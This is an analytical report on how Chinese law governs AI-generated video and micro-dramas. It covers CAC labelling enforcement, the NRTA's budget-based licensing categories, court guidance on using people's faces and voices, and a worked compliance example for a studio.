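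During an inspection under Article 19, the provider must supply explanations, technical help and data, and the inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. Under Article 21 of the deep synthesis rules, if the CAC or another competent authority finds a serious security risk in a video service, it can also order the provider to stop registering users or updating content while the provider fixes the problem.

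The CAC blocks a foreign service under Article 20 by instructing other bodies, such as network operators, to take technical measures against it. A Chinese company that builds its app on a foreign model is itself a provider and has to meet all the duties above.

### Penalties and enforcement

Under Article 21, a provider may face statutory penalties or, as a fallback, suspension. It may also face police penalties or prosecution if its conduct is a public-order offence or a crime. The deep synthesis rules call for heavier penalties within existing law when a violation has serious consequences.

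The CAC began enforcing the labelling rules within three months. On 25 November 2025 it announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*. By February 2026 a campaign against unlabelled AI content had led to penalties for 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, TechNode reported in *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

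On 28 April 2026, nearly eight months after the labelling rules took effect, the CAC announced that three products from ByteDance, a company with ample money and staff for compliance, had failed to label AI content effectively. They were the video editor CapCut (Jianying in China), the virtual-character app Catbox (Maoxiang) and the AI creation platform Dreamina (Jimeng) (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules (TechNode, 2026, *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content*). Reuters reported that the authorities had summoned, warned and penalised those responsible but gave no details, so the size of any fine is unknown.

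Smaller companies can have their products taken offline. In one of the cases of 15 September 2026, the local cyberspace office did this to a Sichuan company's mini-program that generated text and images. The mini-program lacked visible labels, metadata labels and labels on exported files. The company had also skipped its security assessment, so labelling was not the only reason for the removal, although HexCode treats the case as proof that poor labelling can lead directly to removal. The Jiangsu company, which had skipped only the assessment, received a warning and an order to correct the problem. The contrast suggests that the missing labels contributed to the harsher penalty, but two cases from different provinces are weak evidence.

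By September 2026 a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The total also covers vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and removal counts do not measure what share of AI video is properly labelled. In response to the campaign, platforms including Douyin and Bilibili expanded their databases for recognising manipulated faces and cloned voices, and the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo began rechecking apps they had already listed.

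Users also face penalties. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases of online rumours about businesses that the police publicised in August 2026, several of them involving AI. In one, a man in Henan used AI to fake a video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin. Across the 14 cases, most of those involved received administrative penalties and one faced criminal charges.

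The CAC and its local offices acted against ByteDance and the Sichuan company, although the NRTA had co-issued the labelling rules. Legal 500's survey of enforcement names the CAC, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator, and gives health and finance regulators as examples of sector supervisors. It does not mention the NRTA.

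## When film and television rules apply

The CAC is the main regulator of a company that offers a text-to-video tool. Once someone uses the tool to make a series and shows it to the public, the NRTA's rules on programmes apply too. They would apply even without the film and television exception, because the NRTA regulated online series before 2023. The exception instead determines how far the Interim Measures still bind the person who makes the series.

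### The wording of the exception

The exception, which was not in the April draft, is a single sentence in Article 2.

| Phrase | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 国家 | The state | The other rules must be national, but need not be laws or administrative regulations, as Article 23 requires for licences |
| 利用生成式人工智能服务从事 | Using generative AI services to engage in | The clause concerns people who use a service, not the company that supplies it |
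| 新闻出版、影视制作、文艺创作等活动 | News publishing, film and television production, artistic creation and other activities | The list is open-ended, but it names making programmes, not showing them |
| 另有规定的 | Where there are other provisions | Without such provisions, the exception has no effect |
| 从其规定 | Those provisions are to be followed | The other rules apply |

A tool's provider is therefore not exempt from the Interim Measures just because its customers make television. The exception also does not affect the deep synthesis rules or the 2025 labelling rules, which are separate texts with their own scope.

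It is less clear what counts as a provision of "the state". A formal departmental rule from the NRTA almost certainly qualifies. The NRTA also steers the industry through short "management notices" (管理提示) and speeches by officials. A producer could reasonably doubt that a speech displaces a rule signed by seven authorities.

### Replacement or priority

On one reading, film and television rules replace the Interim Measures for the activity they cover. On the other, both apply, and the film and television rules prevail only where the two conflict.

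The wording gives the replacement reading some support. The sentence requires people to follow the other provisions, without the qualifier "where they are inconsistent" that the Legislation Law uses when it ranks special rules above general ones. The China Project seems to have read it this way in 2023, when it wrote that these fields would be subject to separate rules.

The next paragraph of Article 2 supports the opposite reading. The CAC excluded research and in-house use there with the words "do not apply" (不适用), and it could have used the same words for film and television. Replacement would also leave gaps, because a rule on dramas is unlikely to cover everything in the Interim Measures. A priority rule, by contrast, serves a practical purpose. Departmental rules rank equally, so without one a conflict between the NRTA's rules and the Interim Measures would have to go to the State Council.

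The NRTA's 2026 rules on micro-dramas, which are series of very short episodes made mainly for phones, also fit the second reading better. Article 34 requires producers and platforms that use AI to follow "relevant state rules" (国家有关规定) and to label every episode as those rules require. The NRTA evidently expected other rules on AI to keep applying to dramas. However, it may have had only the labelling rules in mind, so Article 34 supports the second reading but does not prove it.

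The better reading is that film and television rules take priority over the Interim Measures rather than replace them, but the choice makes little difference at present. Most of the Measures bind providers, and the exception does not cover providers. If the film and television rules did replace the Measures, producers would mainly be freed from Article 4, which applies to users as well as providers and prohibits illegal content and the infringement of other people's rights, but the micro-drama rules and the Civil Code contain similar prohibitions.

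### Licensing, as expected in 2023

The China Project expected that news, film and the arts "could see tighter control in the form of licensing and ex-ante assessment", meaning review before release. This has largely happened for micro-dramas, though AI was not the original reason. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), review became compulsory in June 2024, when the NRTA barred unreviewed micro-dramas from the internet. The NRTA reviewed series costing over 1 million yuan, provincial bureaus reviewed those costing between 300,000 and 1 million, and platforms reviewed cheaper ones.

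On 24 June 2026 the NRTA published draft Measures for the Development of Micro-Dramas, which set out three categories based on budget and subject (Global Times, *China releases draft regulation on micro-drama development*, 2026). The comment period ended on 23 July, according to MyDramaList (2026). The NRTA published the final rules on 31 July, and they took effect on 1 September. The full text is in 新京报's *《微短剧发展管理办法》公布 9月1日起施行* (2026). State broadcaster CCTV calls them China's first departmental rule devoted to micro-dramas, which ranks them above the earlier guidance and level with the Interim Measures.

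The micro-drama measures cover series with episodes of less than twenty minutes, a clear theme, a continuous plot and prominent characters. *《微短剧发展管理办法》9月1日起施行* (白, 2026) lists the screens involved, ranging from phones and televisions to watches and cars.

Article 5 of the measures leaves the monetary thresholds to the NRTA, which can change them without amending the measures. The NRTA set the first AI-specific thresholds in a notice of 25 June, reported by Xinhua, and kept them in a notice of 17 August, which DoNews reproduces in full.

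| Category | Mainly AI-generated | Mainly live-action | Before production | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 800,000 yuan or more | 3 million yuan or more | Filing, and public notice by the NRTA | Official review and a distribution licence |
| Two | 300,000 to under 800,000 yuan | 1 million to under 3 million yuan | Provinces may require filing | Official review and an approval document |
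| Three | Under 300,000 yuan | Under 1 million yuan | No filing | Platform review and a programme number |

A series also falls into category one, whatever its budget, if its main plot involves a special subject such as politics, the military, diplomacy, religion, ethnic affairs, the courts or the police. Interactive dramas, in which viewers choose between branches of the plot, fall under the AI or live-action column, depending on how the producer made most of the content. Under Article 17, nobody may show a series that lacks the licence, document or number for its category.

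The NRTA thus treats AI series more strictly at the same budget. A romance that costs 900,000 yuan needs a distribution licence if it is mainly AI-generated, but only a platform's review if actors perform it. According to the June notice, AI has cut production costs considerably, so the lower threshold may simply keep series of similar scale in the same category.

The 2023 prediction holds only in part for the cheapest productions. Feng Anrong, who runs an AI production studio, says low-quality AI dramas can cost only hundreds of yuan (Chen, 2026, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes*). Unless a series of this kind covers a special subject, the platform reviews it and no official sees it before release. The licence applies to the finished series, as it would if people had filmed it, and none of the rules creates a licence for the use of AI itself.

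### Altered classics, labels and human review

The NRTA has also acted against "AI magic alteration" (AI魔改), the use of AI to rework scenes from well-known films and series. Its online audiovisual department warned platforms about such clips in a December 2024 notice, after users had turned a palace drama into a gunfight. In January 2026 the NRTA ran a month-long campaign focused on altered versions of the classic novels and of historical and revolutionary dramas. Global Times reported that major platforms took down over 8,000 AI-altered videos in May 2026.

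At a press conference on 17 September 2026, the NRTA set out its position on the use of AI in all kinds of programmes, from television dramas to variety shows and cartoons. According to 澎湃新闻's *广电总局：使用AI的广电视听节目必须添加标识，严禁AI魔改* (2026), programmes made with AI must carry a label, people must review the key stages of production and the finished programme, and "magic alteration" (魔改) is strictly forbidden. Article 34 already required the label for micro-dramas. For other programmes, the statement indicates what the NRTA will demand, but any legal duty must come from the labelling rules or another formal text.

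It is unclear how much AI use triggers the label. The budget thresholds distinguish series that are "mainly" AI-generated from those that are mainly live-action, but Article 34 omits "mainly" and refers to micro-dramas generated or made with AI. Read literally, it requires a label on every episode of a live-action series with one generated street scene, even though the series keeps the higher live-action thresholds. A cautious producer would therefore label every episode, including those without the scene.

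Jiang (2026) reports in *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* that by November the NRTA was also calling on platforms to review everything before release, using people as well as software. It promised action against plagiarism using AI, unauthorised remakes and the unauthorised use of faces and voices.

### The December 2026 measures

The NRTA turned that call into an instruction on 1 December 2026, at a meeting with provincial bureaus and the main platforms. The NRTA's announcement, which 新京报 carried in full, sets out eight measures. Most of them apply to all micro-dramas, whether or not the producer used AI:

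- Platforms must remove vulgar and harmful series, and sharply reduce the share of stock plots such as the domineering boss, rebirth and time travel. Their algorithms may not favour these plots.
- Series for children go to a higher level of review.
- By the end of the year, platforms must stop paying people to watch. They must also remind viewers more often to take a break.
- Individuals must upload micro-dramas through a dedicated channel, and platforms must review every one.
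- People must review all series before release, and platforms must also deal with those already online.
- The NRTA will check that platforms hold the right licences. During the campaign it will punish violations with public criticism or a suspension of new episodes.

Article 33, then only three months old, allowed platforms to use patrols and emergency procedures to manage short amateur videos that resembled micro-dramas. The announcement tightens this rule by requiring review of all micro-dramas that individuals upload, but it does not define the difference between an amateur sketch and a micro-drama. The detailed rules that the NRTA is now drafting to implement the measures could clarify the distinction.

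Oscar Zhou, a media scholar at the University of Kent, considers the intervention unprecedented because it covers both content and the ways platforms attract and reward viewers. *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year's Worth of Microdramas* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him from The Guardian.

### The published figures

Wang Xiaoliang, who heads the NRTA's online audiovisual department, said in September that about 430,000 micro-dramas came out in the first eight months of 2026, over 90% of them made with AI. He said this was 13 times the total for 2025, according to China.org.cn's *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (2026), which is consistent with the 33,000 reported for that year. Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Short Drama Rules, Removing Thousands of Videos* (2026) gives a later count of 490,000 for the first nine months, also over 90% AI-generated.

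At the earlier rate, about 1,770 new series appear every day. If each lasted an hour, about 220 people watching eight hours a day could see them all once. Large platforms could therefore have people review every series in full. The real workload is heavier, because platforms showing the same category three series must each review their own version, and all of them also have older series to check.

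The NRTA announced on 1 December that platforms had taken down 195,000 harmful or vulgar micro-dramas during the year, "cleaned up" (清理) 280,000 formulaic works and dealt with 42,000 items involving stolen faces or voices. It counts all three in 部次, a unit for instances rather than distinct titles. A series that three platforms removed could count three times, and one that was both vulgar and formulaic might appear under both headings. Landymore adds the first two figures and reports nearly 500,000 deleted micro-dramas, which the announcement does not support. For the same reason, dividing 195,000 by 490,000 does not give the share of new series removed.

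In September, Wang had given a much lower figure of 68,000 micro-dramas removed since January. Removals may have accelerated in the autumn, but the two figures may also be in different units. Wang said that over 90% of the content targeted by then involved AI-produced micro-dramas. The December announcement doesn't include such a share, so its figure of 195,000 removals can't be treated as a count of AI dramas.

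### Recognisable faces and voices

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes, *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. It tells courts how to apply existing law, mainly the Civil Code, and covers any use of AI, including in dramas.

Under point 4, a person can sue if someone uses AI to process their name or likeness without consent, generates a digital figure that people can identify as them, and uses or publishes it. The figure does not have to be an exact copy. Because the guidance mentions names as well as likenesses, it also covers a producer who types an actor's name into a prompt without uploading a photograph.

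The test for voices is narrower. It covers someone who uses a person's voice as training material and imitates its timbre, intonation and pronunciation so that listeners can identify the speaker. A producer who gets a similar voice by chance, or from a written description, would not be covered. Close relatives can sue over the unauthorised digital figure of a dead person.

Wu Xiaolin, a Beijing lawyer whom Chen interviewed, sums up the standard for AI dramas as "identifiable equals infringement". This is a useful warning to producers, but it leaves out consent and the exceptions in other laws, and it makes the test sound easier to apply than it is. Some producers blend the faces of several stars, and Chen reports that this practice and slight changes to voices make infringement hard to establish. A court would have to decide whether viewers recognise one particular actor or only a familiar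 type.

Speed matters as much as liability, because a micro-drama can earn most of its money before a trial begins. China Youth Daily reports that under point 8, a victim facing harm that would be hard to repair can seek an injunction against the user, the platform or the AI provider. The provider's liability usually depends on notice. Under point 7, it must compensate the victim if it receives preliminary evidence and the complainant's real identity but does not take timely action, such as stopping the generation of the infringing content.

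Producers should also be careful with plots and characters. Anyone who uses AI to make a work substantially similar to an earlier one they knew of, or should have known of, infringes copyright unless an exception such as fair use applies. Because opinion was too divided, the court left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright and how to treat the training of models on works without permission.

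### One AI micro-drama from tool to screen

A studio in Hangzhou plans a romance series of 40 two-minute episodes. It will use a public text-to-video service to generate nearly all of the series, at a cost of 400,000 yuan. The male lead will have the face and voice of a well-known actor. The budget and subject put the series in category two.

| Step | Who is responsible | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
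| Assess and file the tool, screen prompts, mark the output | Tool's provider | Interim Measures, deep synthesis and labelling rules |
| Obtain the actor's consent for face and voice | Producer | Civil Code; Article 4 of the Interim Measures |
| Check whether the province requires filing before production | Producer | NRTA's micro-drama measures |
| Submit the finished series and obtain an approval document | Producer | NRTA's micro-drama measures |
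| Label each episode in a prominent place | Producer and platform | NRTA's micro-drama measures, with details in the labelling rules |
| Hold a licence, check the approval document and show only the approved version | Platform | NRTA's rules |
| Check permission for the face and voice, and have people review the series | Platform | NRTA's instructions of September to December 2026 |
| Check the file's metadata and add a notice for viewers | Platform | Labelling rules |

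The tool's provider has no part in the approval of the series. If the studio used only its own in-house model, there would be no provider under the Interim Measures, but the studio would still need the approval document because the requirement applies to the series, regardless of the tool used.

The studio applies to the broadcasting bureau of its province, Zhejiang. The authorities have 20 days to decide on a category one application, including ten for expert review, and the measures encourage provinces to handle category two applications faster. The studio also needs the actor's consent, because the actor can sue even over an approved series.

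The platform's duties come mostly from the NRTA's own powers. If the platform shows the series without the approval document, Article 44 of the micro-drama measures requires the authorities to apply the penalties in the State Council's broadcasting regulations, and they do not need the Interim Measures to act. The instruction on human review is a weaker legal instrument than the micro-drama measures, but a platform that ignores it risks a suspension of new episodes.

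Small changes to the plan would change which procedure applies. If the budget were 250,000 yuan, the series would fall into category three, and the platform would review it and give it a number. If the studio made the male lead a detective and built the main plot around a police investigation, the series would move to category one whatever its budget. The studio would then need a programme production licence before it could file, and would have to file before generating the first scene. If it later changed the lead's basic character or the overall direction of the story, it would have to file again. AI makes such changes cheap to produce, but the filing rules are the same as for a series with actors.
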